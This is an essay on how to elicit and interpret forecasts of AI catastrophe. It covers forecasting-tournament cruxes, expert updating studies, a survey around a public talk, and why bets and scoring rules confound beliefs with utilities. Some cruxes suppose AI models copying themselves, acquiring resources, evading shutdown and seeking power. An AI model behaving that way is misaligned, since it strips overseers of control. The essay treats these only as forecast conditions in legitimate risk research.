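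The groups made similar long-range forecasts of AI capability, so differing expectations about capability probably don't explain their disagreement about AI risk. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields of cognitive work, and the median worried participant gave 88%. If we assume that a catastrophe requires AI of this kind, conditioning on its arrival raises the sceptics' final median probability of catastrophe only from 0.12% to 0.13%, and the worried group's from 20% to 23%. The worried group's odds are still more than 200 times the sceptics' odds.

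The groups expected very different things to happen afterwards. The median forecast for when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future was 2045 among the worried participants and 2450 among the sceptics. Some sceptics thought AI would lack physical abilities long after it had mastered cognitive ones, or that people would decide not to deploy it widely.

The gap also shrank when the organisers asked about a longer period and a wider set of bad outcomes, which included extinction, the loss of half the population and a collapse in human well-being.

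| Median probability of at least one bad outcome | Worried group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| None by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

A sceptic who gives a 0.12% chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 may still think AI is fairly likely to go badly wrong at some point. The low figure partly reflects a belief that the worst outcomes would take longer than a lifetime to arrive, so it does not measure confidence in the technology alone.

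Other studies state the condition as a scenario, as the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel did with slow and rapid progress. The median expert's odds were 5.4 times as high in the rapid scenario as in the slow one, a larger difference than the worried group of 2023 gave for any single capability in the table. Rapid progress means many capabilities arriving together, so it should shift the odds more than a single test result would, though the panel was also forecasting a less extreme outcome.

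According to MIT Sloan, MIT researchers used the Delphi method, in which experts give their judgments over several rounds, to assess 24 kinds of AI risk between 2025 and 2030 under two scenarios. In the first, organisations and governments carry on as they are, and in the second they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nobody took extra precautions.

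Because the study specifies the response, experts do not have to guess how society will react, as forecasters had to when asked about warning shots. But it does not specify how AI will progress, so an expert's answer still combines a forecast of what AI will be able to do with a judgment of how dangerous that would be. The study also counted more than $100 billion of damage as catastrophic, so a 10% chance of catastrophe in its results is a much weaker claim than a 10% chance of extinction.

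## Whether forecasters update as they said they would

A forecaster who says that a test result would raise their probability of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1% is predicting how they would update. A laboratory that wants to know whose mind the result would change can use the answer only if that prediction is roughly right. To check it, a researcher has to record the answer, wait for the result, and then ask for the forecaster's probability again.

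### Reputational bets

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran a check of this kind on experts in politics and economics during a forecasting project that lasted almost twenty years, which he describes in his book *Expert Political Judgment*. Experts said in advance how probable various outcomes were if their own view of the world was right, and how probable if a rival view was right. These answers, which Tetlock called "reputational bets", give a likelihood ratio. He used it to calculate how confident each expert should be in their own view after the outcome, and compared that with the confidence they then reported.

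Tetlock also placed the experts on a scale from "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything, to "foxes", who combine many smaller ones. Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that after a surprising result, foxes updated their beliefs by about 59% of the amount Bayes' rule prescribed, and hedgehogs by 19%. In some exercises, hedgehogs updated in the wrong direction.

Suppose an expert is 70% confident in their own view, and then an event occurs that they had said was four times as likely under the rival view as under their own. The likelihood ratio for their own view is 1/4, which lowers their odds from 7/3 to 7/12.

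| | Confidence afterwards | Likelihood ratio this implies |
|---|---|---|
| Prescribed by the expert's own answers | 37% | 1/4 |
| Moves 59% of the way | 50% | 1/2.3 |
| Moves 19% of the way | 64% | 1/1.3 |

Anyone who relied on the advance answers would expect this expert to switch sides. The hedgehog still thinks their own view is probably right.

Tetlock calculated the 37%, and the expert never stated it. Some of the shortfall may therefore come from the difficulty of combining a prior with evidence. When Edwards's students, who had no reputation to protect, combined the two themselves, they moved only about 40% as far as when a computer did it for them. The foxes did well by that standard, but the hedgehogs' 19% suggests that something else also limited their updating. In FRI's studies of cruxes, forecasters stated the final probability directly, so one who later fell short of it would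 be departing from their own number.

Collins reports that when experts forecast an event, they nearly always gave its probability on the assumption that their own view was correct. If an event has a 20% chance under the expert's view and an 80% chance under the rival view, an expert who is 70% confident in their own view should give it 38% overall. An expert who answers 20% has ignored the possibility of being wrong. A forecaster of AI risk who estimated P(C) this way would expect too few surprises, and the crux would usually look less informative than it is.

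### How experts explained not moving

CXO Advisory lists three defences from Tetlock's chapter: the prediction was wrong only about timing, it was a close call, or the expert had bad luck. Collins adds that some experts said they had made the "right mistake", because it is better to be safe than sorry, and some said the questions covered too short a period.

The close-call defence can be reasonable. If a coup fails because one general hesitates, the expert who predicted it has less reason to revise their views than if nobody had attempted one. But experts used the defence selectively, and almost none of them applied it to a rival's prediction that had nearly come true.

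An expert who thinks an event may come late should already allow for that in the advance answer, by giving the event a lower probability of happening by the deadline. In FRI's 2023 study, the median member of the worried group would drop from 25% to 22.8% if evaluators found no dangerous abilities by the end of 2030. A member might then be tempted to decide that the abilities are merely delayed and take back some of that drop. An interviewer could prevent this by asking in advance, "If the answer is no in 2030 but you still expect a yes by 2033, what will your probability be?"

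The "right mistake" defence rests on how bad a missed danger is compared with a false alarm, so it can justify acting on a danger that turned out not to be real, but not having called it probable. Someone who considers a missed danger 99 times as bad as a false alarm should act at a probability of 1%, and doesn't need to say 30% to make the case. If they said 30% out of caution, their utilities had already influenced the probability they stated. Tetlock adjusted his scoring to allow for such defences, and the hedgehogs still did worse.

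In his talk *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs*, Tetlock (2007) recalled political advisers in the 1980s who rationalised their wrong predictions about the Soviet Union. Liberals had been sure that Reagan was a dangerous idiot, and conservatives had been sure that the Soviet Union was permanent. He called this an "outcome-irrelevant learning structure", in which no result leads anyone to correct their views.

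Many of Tetlock's experts also remembered assigning higher probabilities to what happened than they actually had. People who believe they predicted an event see no reason to change their minds. An interviewer should therefore keep the written forecast and ask for the new belief before showing the forecaster both.

Political leanings are little help in predicting who will change their beliefs. Bowes, Clark and colleagues (2025) gave 6,181 Americans evidence about political claims and found that ideology and extremism were only weakly related to how much people revised their beliefs (*An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right, symmetry thesis, or rigidity-of-extremes*).

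### Imagined evidence and real evidence

Laboratory experiments can compare the two kinds of update more cleanly, because the experimenter knows the correct answer. In *Contingent Belief Updating*, Aina, Amelio and Brütt (2024) told 450 people how many blue and orange balls were in each of two bags. A computer picked a bag at random and drew a ball from it, and participants judged which bag the ball had come from.

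One group saw the ball's colour before answering. A second group gave two answers before seeing the ball, one for each possible colour. The third group also answered without seeing it, but considered only one possible colour. The researchers measured each group's average distance from the correct probability and the weight it gave to the evidence. This weight is the power to which people in effect raise the likelihood ratio, and the correct value is 1. The last column shows the probability that someone with each weight would reach after starting at 50% and seeing evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4, when the correct answer is 80%.

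| | Average error | Weight on evidence | Belief after a ratio of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw the ball | 7.2 points | 0.76 | 74% |
| Imagined both colours | 9.6 points | 0.70 | 73% |
| Imagined one colour | 11.2 points | 0.63 | 71% |

All three groups updated too little, and people who imagined a single colour updated least. The difference in weight between the first two groups could be due to chance. Only one of the 38 economists whom the researchers had asked for predictions expected imagined evidence to make people less accurate.

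FRI's 2023 question resembles the third version, since it asked only what forecasters would think if the crux happened. If the gap between 0.63 and 0.76 carried over to AI risk, a sceptic who said that a finding would move them from 0.1% to 1% would actually move to about 1.6% on receiving it. This extrapolates a long way from an experiment with coloured balls, but it suggests that even honest forecasters' hypothetical answers may understate how much they would update.

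When the two colours were equally strong evidence, asking about both outcomes removed the extra error that came from imagining the evidence. It made no difference when one colour was stronger, partly because some people answered as if the colours were equally strong. In most cruxes about AI, one outcome is stronger evidence than the other. For the median sceptic, finding dangerous abilities has a likelihood ratio of about 10, while finding none has a ratio close to 1.

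The question about the other outcome is still worth asking because it exposes people who become more confident in the same bag whichever colour comes up, which a coherent person can't do. For the bags that Aina and colleagues used to test this, 6% of answer pairs broke this rule among people who saw the ball, compared with 8% among those who imagined both colours and 14% among those who imagined one.

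People may fall short in the hypothetical case because they don't notice what the event would imply. *Failures of Contingent Thinking* (2020) describes a voting experiment by Esponda and Vespa in which each person had a clue about the correct colour and voted alongside computers. The person's vote mattered only if the computers split, and a split was informative, so the right strategy was to vote as though one had occurred. After 40 rounds, 80% of participants still weren't doing this. Participants did better in a version where they saw the computers' votes first.

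*Limited belief propagation and contingent thinking* (2026) offers a theory of why this happens. In its model, people reason through more steps from a known fact than from a supposition. A forecaster who imagines that models can evade shutdown might conclude that powerful AI is closer than they thought and stop there. If a real finding showed that models can evade shutdown, the forecaster might also consider how little time that leaves for safety research. If the theory is right, answers to hypothetical questions will be least reliable for cruxes that bear on U through many steps.

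In the laboratory, people with nothing at stake reacted more to real evidence than to imagined evidence, but Tetlock's experts, who had views to defend, reacted less than their own answers required. Forecasters of AI risk both reason from imagined events and have views to defend, so their real updates could be larger or smaller than the ones they stated.

### Underweighting the evidence or the prior

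Someone who ends up in the wrong place may have misjudged the evidence or failed to give their earlier belief its due. Economists separate the two with a formula that goes back to David Grether's work in 1980:

log odds after = b × log odds before + c × log likelihood ratio

Bayes' rule sets both weights to 1. A value of c below 1 means that the person underweights the evidence, and a value of b below 1 means that they underweight the prior, which is known as base-rate neglect. A researcher needs several updates from different starting points to estimate both weights, because different pairs of weights can produce the same update. The expert who went from 70% to 50% when they should have reached 37% might have given the prior full weight and the evidence 60%, or the prior 80% and the evidence 48%. When both bags are equally likely, as in the experiment above, the prior log odds are zero,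 so b has no effect.

In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024) varied the starting probability between a quarter and a half, as well as the strength of the evidence, and found modest base-rate neglect. Even modest neglect could matter a great deal in AI forecasting, because many forecasters start far from 50%. A sceptic at 0.1% who gave the prior 90% of its proper weight would rise to 0.2% after reading a report that contained no evidence either way, and an analyst might then credit the report with a likelihood ratio of 2.

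Augenblick and colleagues found the same pattern as the poker chip experiments, in which people overreacted to weak evidence and underreacted to strong evidence. Participants saw a card from one of two decks with different mixtures of spades and diamonds. They updated too little when the card strongly favoured one deck, and too much when it favoured a deck in which fewer than 60% of the cards were of that suit (a likelihood ratio below 1.5). They treated the weakest evidence as if it were twice as strong as it was. The researchers explain that people usually know which direction to update in but not how far, so they treat all evidence as moderately strong. Basketball fans estimating a team's chance of winning likewise overreacted to baskets in the first quarter and underreacted to baskets in the fourth.

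Much AI news is weak evidence about catastrophe. Suppose a forecaster who puts the probability of catastrophe at 10% reads twenty independent stories pointing towards danger, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.1. They should end up at 43%. If they treat each story as twice as strong on the logarithmic scale, as though its ratio were 1.21, they will reach 83%. The same forecaster might underreact to a dangerous-capability finding with a ratio of 10.

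How people update may also depend on how the question is worded. Fan, Liang and Peng (2022), in *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, found that people given the same information underreacted when judging an underlying state and overreacted when forecasting a future outcome. So one person might update too little on whether AI is hard to control, which is a state, and too much on whether it will cause a catastrophe, which is an outcome. Ba, Bohren and Imas (2024), in *Over- and Underreaction to Information*, also predict overreaction in complex environments, and AI is far more complex than a laboratory task with two bags of balls. The underreaction common in laboratories may therefore be a poor guide to forecasts of AI risk.

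### Why expected future belief must equal present belief

The rule that made Yael expect no net change in her probability applies to every coherent forecaster. For any crux,

P(U) = P(C) × P(U | C) + P(not-C) × P(U | not-C)

The left-hand side is the forecaster's current belief, and the right-hand side is the average of the two beliefs they might hold after the crux resolves, weighted by how likely each is.

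Suppose a sceptic at 0.1% sees a 50% chance of revising their forecast by 2030, and expects any revision to be a doubling. Their forecast now should be 0.15%, the average of 0.2% and an unchanged 0.1%. They could coherently stay at 0.1% only if they would drop to zero whenever the doubling didn't happen.

A sceptic who says "I'll probably go up" isn't always making a mistake. They might also expect many small decreases as years pass safely, and not think of these as revisions. Or they might expect to give in to social pressure. The rule only covers changes that come from learning something, so they don't have to adopt a belief now just because they expect to be pressured into it later. An interviewer who hears this answer should ask what the forecaster expects to learn, and why their current forecast doesn't already account for it.

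Defences like those of Tetlock's experts break the rule too. The expert at 70% should fall to 37% if the surprising event happens, which has a 38% chance, and rise to 90% if it doesn't. Weighted by probability, these average 70%. An expert who rises to 90% if the event doesn't happen but falls only to 64% if it does will average 80%. Repeated over a career, this would make them more confident on average.

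The rule also leads to a test that works before anyone knows whether U is true. Augenblick and colleagues compare *movement*, the sum of the squared changes in a person's probability p, with *uncertainty reduction*, the fall in p × (1 − p). This product is highest when p is 50% and zero at certainty. For a Bayesian, movement and uncertainty reduction are equal on average. The forecaster from earlier sections is at 10% and would go to 30% with probability 20% or to 5% with probability 80%. Their expected movement is 0.2 × 0.2² + 0.8 × 0.05², or 0.01, and their uncertainty falls by the same amount on average, from 0.09 to 0.08.

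Someone whose forecast swings between 10% and 20% every month accumulates movement without becoming less uncertain. In data from sports betting and share prices, beliefs moved too much when the outcome was far off and too little, or about the right amount, when it was close. The year 2100 is very far off, so we might expect p(doom) forecasts for that date to swing too much. A single person's swings prove little, because movement and the reduction in uncertainty need to be equal only on average. The sports data covered about 260,000 events, and asking thousands of AI forecasters wouldn't provide a comparable sample because they all see the same news.

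### The 2023 cruxes in 2026

Of the 37 cruxes in the 2023 study, 36 have a deadline in 2030, and the one about economic growth runs to 2070. A crux can resolve "yes" at any time but "no" only at its deadline, so forecasters who promised to change their minds after a "no" don't have to do so yet. The cruxes also differ in how well they could test whether forecasters keep their promises. The likelihood ratios below are rough because they come from group medians.

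| Crux | Worried group's P(C) and likelihood ratio | Sceptics' P(C) and likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25%, 1.0 | 1%, 10 |
| Developers try to disable an expensive system after it seeks power | 30%, 1.3 | 5%, 2.0 |
| AI solves novel mathematics problems | 10%, 0.75 | 20%, 1.2 |

A breakthrough in mathematics would be a poor test. The sceptics thought it twice as probable as the worried group did, and their median answer implied that it would raise their forecast only from 0.1% to 0.12%. Nobody could distinguish an update that small from ordinary inconsistency, because the sceptics' ratio for the evaluations changed fourfold between two versions of the question.

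Forecasters could disagree over whether the crux about disabling a system has happened. Rosenberg and colleagues specified that the system must have cost at least $10 million to develop, and that its developers must have tried to "disable or destroy" it after at least one instance of power-seeking behaviour. If a developer suspended such a system for a month and then retrained it, a sceptic could deny that this counted. The evaluations crux is met only if METR or a similar project concludes that the most advanced models have all three abilities "in the wild". The evaluations crux is also the only one of the three on which the sceptics said they would change their forecasts a lot.

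The same people could take part in a partial test before 2030. Yael, the worried participant in the median pair for the evaluations crux, put U at 22.9%. She gave a positive finding a 31.5% chance, and would move to 30.5% after a positive finding and to 19.4% if the deadline passed without one. Suppose she thought the finding equally likely to come at any time between May 2023 and the end of 2030. About 45% of that period had passed by October 2026. If no evaluator had reported the three abilities by then, and nothing else had changed, the chance of a finding in the time left would be about 20%, and her probability of U should have fallen to 21.6%. If she answered 25%, an interviewer could ask what else she had learned. The test would need Yael's own forecast, because a new panel's median can't show whether any individual updated as they said they would.

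A few participants responded to real events during the study, including the three worried members who lowered their forecasts because AI risk was getting more attention.

| Change in forecast | Likelihood ratio of everything that changed it |
|---|---|
| 60% to 30% | 0.29 |
| 25% to 20% | 0.75 |
| 21% to 18% | 0.83 |

The second person wrote that the response had exceeded their "(fairly high) expectations". A coherent forecaster should reason this way, because the 25% already accounted for the attention they expected. The first person attributed the change only partly to the public response, so 0.29 overstates that response's effect.

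Their reaction contrasts with the group's answers to a hypothetical crux about public concern, where the median P(U) was 25% if the crux happened and 20.5% if it didn't. The group seems to have taken hypothetical concern as a sign that something had gone wrong, while the three who moved took real concern as a sign that help was coming. The crux may have described a different kind of concern, and those three may not have shared the median view, so this is only weak evidence that people can get the direction of their own updates wrong.

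Six of the worried participants changed their forecasts, and all six lowered them. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts and four lowered them, excluding one who was correcting a typing error. The participants had all watched the same two months of events, so one pleasant surprise could account for most of the six changes. Six changes in the same direction would be suspicious if each person had received separate news.

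### Before and after a public talk

In March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments. Their joint paper, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, compares the answers that 89 audience members gave before and after the event. The respondents chose from seven ranges for the probability of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded.

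The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, and the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people (61%) stayed in the same range, while 29 people moved up and 6 moved down.

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
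| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

This is roughly what we would expect if arguments count as evidence only for people who haven't already heard them. The experts' decrease comes from two people and could easily be due to chance. Confidence rose along with the probabilities. The paper treats this as a further sign that people were updating their beliefs, but an audience that had just gone along with a persuasive speaker would probably feel more confident too.

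The paper reports a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 for the overall increase. This ratio measures how strongly the data favour a real shift in the audience over an even split between rises and falls, not how strong the audience found the arguments. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of only about 1.3.

Everyone who came knew from the title what the speaker would argue. If they could also have predicted that he would raise their estimates, they should have given higher ones in the first survey. We can't tell whether they could have, because that survey didn't ask what they expected to think an hour later. With that question, Kestin and Soares could have compared 89 predicted updates with the real ones on the same evening.

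## Why choices and bets alone do not separate beliefs from utilities

Forecasters risk nothing by stating a probability or promising an update. Economists often trust choices more, because people bear the consequences of choosing badly. Perhaps we could learn how likely Ruth thinks a catastrophe is by watching which precautions she supports, or by offering her a bet.

A forecaster's support for a precaution shows only that she expects to lose less by acting than by doing nothing. People with very different beliefs and utilities can be exactly at the action threshold, where the odds on U multiplied by the loss ratio equal 1.

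| Probability of U | Odds on U | Cost ratio | Odds × cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1/99 | 99 | 1 |
| 10% | 1/9 | 9 | 1 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Watching these three people make more decisions wouldn't help, because they could vote the same way for years. If the loss from a needless precaution doubled, all three products would fall to 1/2 and all three people would oppose the precaution. If they then saw evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4, the products would rise to 2 and they would all support it.

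Sohn and Jazayeri (2021), in *Validating model-based Bayesian integration using prior–cost metamers*, used this ambiguity to test whether people track priors and costs separately. They switched people between different pairs of prior and cost function that had the same best response (the "metamers" of the title). People who track the two separately have something to relearn after a switch, while people who found a good response by trial and error do not. The results supported separate tracking when people judged time intervals, but not when they adjusted their movements to rotated visual feedback.

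People can therefore behave as if they had a prior and a cost function without using either. A politician who has learned which positions on AI please voters may have no p(doom) or cost ratio to elicit.

### Prizes whose value depends on the outcome

A bet seems to avoid the problem because the experimenter chooses the stakes. If Ruth would pay up to 20 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if C happens, we might conclude that she gives C a 20% probability.

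In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage gave the standard justification for inferring people's probabilities from their choices. In his framework, a person chooses between acts, and each act leads to some consequence in each possible state of the world. If the person's preferences satisfy certain axioms, we can describe the person as maximising expected utility with a single set of probabilities. But those probabilities are unique only if we assume that each consequence has the same utility in every state, and choices between acts can't confirm that assumption.

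Suppose for the moment that U is a collapse that leaves some survivors. Ruth gives it 10% and thinks a dollar would be worth as much to her afterwards as it is now. Another forecaster, Ines, gives it 50%, but thinks a dollar would be worth only a ninth as much after a collapse because there would be little to buy. A bet pays x dollars if U happens and y dollars if it doesn't. Its expected values are

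Ruth: 0.1x + 0.9y

Ines: 0.5 × (x/9) + 0.5y = 5/9 × (0.1x + 0.9y)

Ines's figure is always five-ninths of Ruth's, so they rank every bet in the same order. No number of bets would show that one thinks a collapse is five times as likely as the other does.

More generally, let v be the value of a dollar if U happens divided by its value if U doesn't happen. The odds at which a person will bet are then

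betting odds on U = v × the person's real odds on U

On the logarithmic scale, this is a sum of two unknowns, as a single p(doom) is the sum of a prior and a likelihood ratio. The table shows the beliefs that are consistent with betting odds of 1 to 9.

| Value of a dollar if U happens, compared with otherwise | Probability of U |
|---|---|
| Twice as much | 5.3% |
| The same | 10% |
| Half as much | 18% |
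| A ninth as much | 50% |
| A hundredth as much | 92% |

We can't choose a prize that keeps its value across states unless we already know which prizes do. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane made this point in 1990 with prizes in two currencies. In a simple version, a dollar buys 100 yen in one state and 200 yen in the other, and someone is indifferent between receiving $1 in the first state and $1 in the second. If dollars keep their value, this person thinks the states are equally likely. But they are also indifferent between 100 yen in the first state and 200 yen in the second, so if yen keep their value, they give the first state a probability of 67%.

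The economists Jacques Drèze and Edi Karni looked for additional evidence that would separate beliefs from utilities. Drèze considered people who can influence which state occurs. Their sacrifices to prevent U indicate how bad they think it would be, but only if we know how much difference they think their efforts make. A researcher who takes a pay cut to work on AI safety may think the danger is great or may expect their own research to help a lot. Karni and his colleagues used the preferences people would have if the probabilities were stipulated, which is close to asking them about their values directly.

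### Why small bets don't help

The mathematician Bruno de Finetti argued that bets reveal probabilities well enough if the stakes are small. People may value an extra dollar less as they get richer, but a bet of a few cents hardly changes their wealth. Kadane and Winkler (1987), in *De Finetti's Methods of Elicitation*, showed that the person's wealth apart from the bet must also be independent of the event.

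Consider an employee of an AI company who thinks there is a 20% chance that the company will have to disable its best system. If it did, her shares would fall and she would lose half her wealth. Suppose the value she places on an extra dollar is inversely proportional to her wealth, so a dollar would be worth twice as much to her in that case. She would then bet as though the probability were 33%, even if the stake were one cent. An investor with the same belief, but whose wealth would double, would bet as though it were 11%.

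*Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, 1999, reprinting an analysis from 1988) examines three ways of eliciting a probability: lotteries, scoring rules and promissory notes. All three work if the expert's utility is linear in money, meaning that an extra dollar is always worth the same. If utility is nonlinear but the expert has no other stake in the event, lotteries still work, while the other two work only approximately, as the payments become very small. If utility is nonlinear and the expert has another stake, all three can give the wrong probability. *Eliciting Beliefs* (Armantier and Treich, 2010) examines similar biases in theory and by experiment, including what happens when people can use the payment for a forecast to hedge against a loss elsewhere.

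Everyone has a stake in human extinction, and nobody could spend a prize after it. The prize's value v is therefore zero, and so are the betting odds, whatever the person believes. Someone who is 90% sure of extinction has no more reason to buy a ticket that pays out if it happens than someone who puts the chance at 0.1%. No buyer will ever collect, so both should be willing to sell these tickets for a penny each, and we could learn nothing about the risk from a market price near zero.

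### Moving the payment to before the catastrophe

One proposed solution is a loan in which the worried person receives money now and repays a larger sum at an agreed date if humanity still exists. Ordinary loans already work this way because nobody will collect debts after extinction, so people who expect extinction soon should be unusually keen to borrow.

Let p be the probability of extinction before the repayment date, and d the value of a future dollar to a surviving borrower, compared with a dollar today. For someone who is just willing to receive $100 now and repay $200 in ten years, (1 − p) × d = 1/2. Several combinations of belief and impatience satisfy this equation.

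| Probability of extinction within ten years | Yearly rate at which the borrower discounts future money |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0% |
| 10% | 6.1% |
| 1% | 7.1% |

To tell a 10% risk from a 1% risk, we would need to know the borrower's discount rate to within a percentage point. Offering loans of several lengths doesn't necessarily help, because a constant yearly risk of extinction affects the value of repayment exactly as constant impatience does.

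The loan would identify p if we could measure d separately, for instance from the same person's decisions about money before AI became a concern. Using that earlier measurement is hard to justify here, because beliefs about AI affect d too. Someone who expects AI to make every survivor rich will care little about repaying $200 in ten years, and will borrow as eagerly as someone who expects to be dead by then.

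Forecasters can also bet on cruxes, which resolve while people are still around to collect. Such bets identify P(C) if a dollar is worth the same to the forecaster whichever way the crux resolves. That assumption is reasonable for a crux about solving mathematics problems, at least for people without investments in AI. It is much less reasonable for the crux about AI systems locking many people out of voting, travel or their money, because a winner might be unable to use the winnings.

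Even when the assumption holds, the forecaster's bets reveal only P(C). The forecaster from earlier sections who gives C a probability of 20% would accept the same bets on C whether P(U | C) was 30% or 3%. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) gives an invented example in which the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2070 ranges from 1% to 20%, depending on whether AI becomes strong at software engineering by 2030 and whether the world economy grows by more than 15% a year by 2045. People could bet on both of these nearer events, but the range from 1% to 20% would still rest on judgments that no one can bet on.

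### Scoring rules

A *scoring rule* pays a forecaster according to the probability they reported and what then happened. Under the quadratic rule, someone who reports r for U receives 1 − (1 − r)² if U happens and 1 − r² if it doesn't. With a real belief of p, the expected value of the payment is

p × v × [1 − (1 − r)²] + (1 − p) × (1 − r²)

This is highest when r/(1 − r) = v × p/(1 − p). If v is 1, forecasters do best by reporting their actual belief. If v is 1/2, a forecaster who believes 10% does best by reporting 5.3%. For extinction v is 0, so every forecaster does best by reporting 0%.

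Experimenters can pay in lottery tickets instead of money, so that a better score means a higher chance of winning a fixed prize. This corrects for people's attitudes to risk, but it doesn't make the prize worth anything after extinction. Points and reputation don't solve the problem either if forecasters value them because they bring other people's respect. A scoring rule would work for someone who wants to have been right even if nobody will ever know. Some forecasters may feel this way, but an interviewer would have to take their word for it.

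### Paying people for what they expect to learn

Two forecasters can give the same probability but expect to learn different amounts before the outcome is known. In *Dynamic Belief Elicitation*, Chambers and Lambert (2021) design payments that reward people for honestly reporting what they expect to learn and, later, what they did learn.

An earlier version by Chambers and Lambert (2018) starts with two people who are about to take a test and think they have a 50% chance of passing. Before the test, each can either accept $6 or wait. After the test, but before seeing their result, those who wait choose between a ticket that pays $10 if they passed and one that pays $10 if they failed. Someone who expects to have no idea how they did should take the $6, because either ticket will be worth $5 to them. Someone who expects to know how they did should wait, because they will pick the winning ticket.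 If a person has a chance *a* of learning the result before choosing and will otherwise learn nothing, waiting is worth 5 + 5*a* dollars, so they should wait if *a* is above 20%.

Varying the sure payment shows what a person expects to learn. The forecaster from earlier sections puts U at 10%, and expects a 20% chance of moving to 30% and an 80% chance of moving to 5% when the crux resolves. Suppose they could wait until then to choose between 10 cents and a ticket that pays $1 if U happens. They would take the ticket if they were at 30% and the 10 cents if they were at 5%, so the right to choose is worth 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 10, or 14 cents. For someone who expects to stay at 10%, it is worth only 10 cents.

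In the full protocol, people first report a distribution over the beliefs they might come to hold. The experimenter then draws the sure payments at random and uses the reported distribution to make the early choice on their behalf. A false report risks a worse choice, so people do best by reporting honestly. This assumes that people update by Bayes' rule and, in the simple version, that they are risk-neutral. The experimenter must also be able to observe the final outcome and base the payment on it.

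The last requirement fails for extinction. A ticket that pays $1 after extinction is worthless, so our forecaster would always take the 10 cents. The right to choose would then be worth 10 cents, whatever they expected to learn. The protocol could work if the final outcome came sooner. For example, a researcher could ask what forecasters expect to learn by 2028 about whether evaluators will report dangerous abilities by 2030, and pay them in 2030. The answers would measure how much forecasters expect to learn about the crux, but not how much they expect to learn about U.

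Paying Ruth to predict her own future p(doom) would give her an incentive to adjust her later answer to match the prediction. Chambers and Lambert show that this incentive remains even if she also receives a quadratic score for the later answer. A small lie barely lowers that score, while the gain from matching the prediction is proportional to the size of the lie. A study that checks whether forecasters update as they said they would should therefore not pay them for consistency.

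### Predicting other people's forecasts

Karger and colleagues propose a payment that doesn't depend on U. In *reciprocal scoring*, organisers randomly assign accurate forecasters to two teams, and each team predicts the other's median forecast. Organisers can score the predictions within days, so forecasters can spend their winnings whatever happens later.

The method measures beliefs about U only if each team expects the other to study the question and report its best guess. In that case, a team's best strategy is to do the same. But other strategies earn the same reward, such as agreeing on a number in advance or guessing whatever seems conventional. Organisers have to make these impractical. Karger and colleagues call it critical that teams can't know each other's priors.

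Scoring people on how well they predict another team's forecast is difficult for AI risk because so many forecasts are public. Anyone who has read that the median superforecaster in 2022 gave AI extinction a 0.38% chance can predict a similar team's answer without thinking about AI. To score well, a forecaster who privately believes 40% should also answer about 0.4%. Utilities can also affect the answers. If everyone knows that the other team rounds its forecasts up out of caution, the scoring rewards people for predicting the rounded-up number.

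Some evidence supports the method. Karger and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which predicting other forecasters' answers often produced forecasts as accurate as predicting events directly. But those events had known outcomes. For questions that won't be resolved for decades, Karger and colleagues only project how well the method will do, and they acknowledge that agreement between teams "may reflect shared misconceptions".

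They would also use reciprocal scoring to assess precautions. Teams would predict each other's estimates of how much a precaution would reduce a risk if governments adopted it immediately. Policymakers could then compare that reduction with the cost. This separates beliefs about whether a precaution works from the value of what it protects, whereas a vote for the precaution combines them. However, the estimates are counterfactual, so no later event can show which team was right.

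### People who don't choose rationally

All these methods assume that people choose what best serves their goals, given what they believe. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines what an observer can infer without that assumption. It describes a person as a *reward function*, which is what the person wants, combined with a *planner*, which turns wants into behaviour and includes the person's biases and mistakes. Even an observer who can predict everything the person will do can't determine the reward function, because for any reward function there is some planner that produces the same behaviour.

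For example, a senator who always votes to regulate AI might want to prevent a catastrophe and vote sensibly. She might care about nothing and vote from habit, or care only about casting those votes. She might even want a catastrophe and be consistently wrong about how to cause one.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation of the senator's behaviour doesn't help. Any explanation that reproduces her behaviour must contain at least as much information as a description of it. "She votes this way from habit" adds almost nothing to that description, so it is about as simple as an explanation can be. A realistic account of her goals and biases is more complex, and about as complex as one in which she has the opposite goals and pursues them backwards.

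The observer therefore needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which behaviour alone can't supply. People often agree in everyday life about who is being irrational, so they must share some of these assumptions. Few would dispute the assumption that the senator wants to avoid extinction, but it rules out only the strangest explanations and leaves open whether her cost ratio is 9 or 99. If bias makes her treat a 1% risk as though it were 10%, her votes will look like those of a careful reasoner with a cost ratio about eleven times as high.

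### Asking without paying

An interviewer can avoid the confound by asking Ruth for her probability and asking separately about her values. This involves no prize, so it doesn't matter what one would be worth after a catastrophe. But Ruth then has no financial reason to think hard or be honest.

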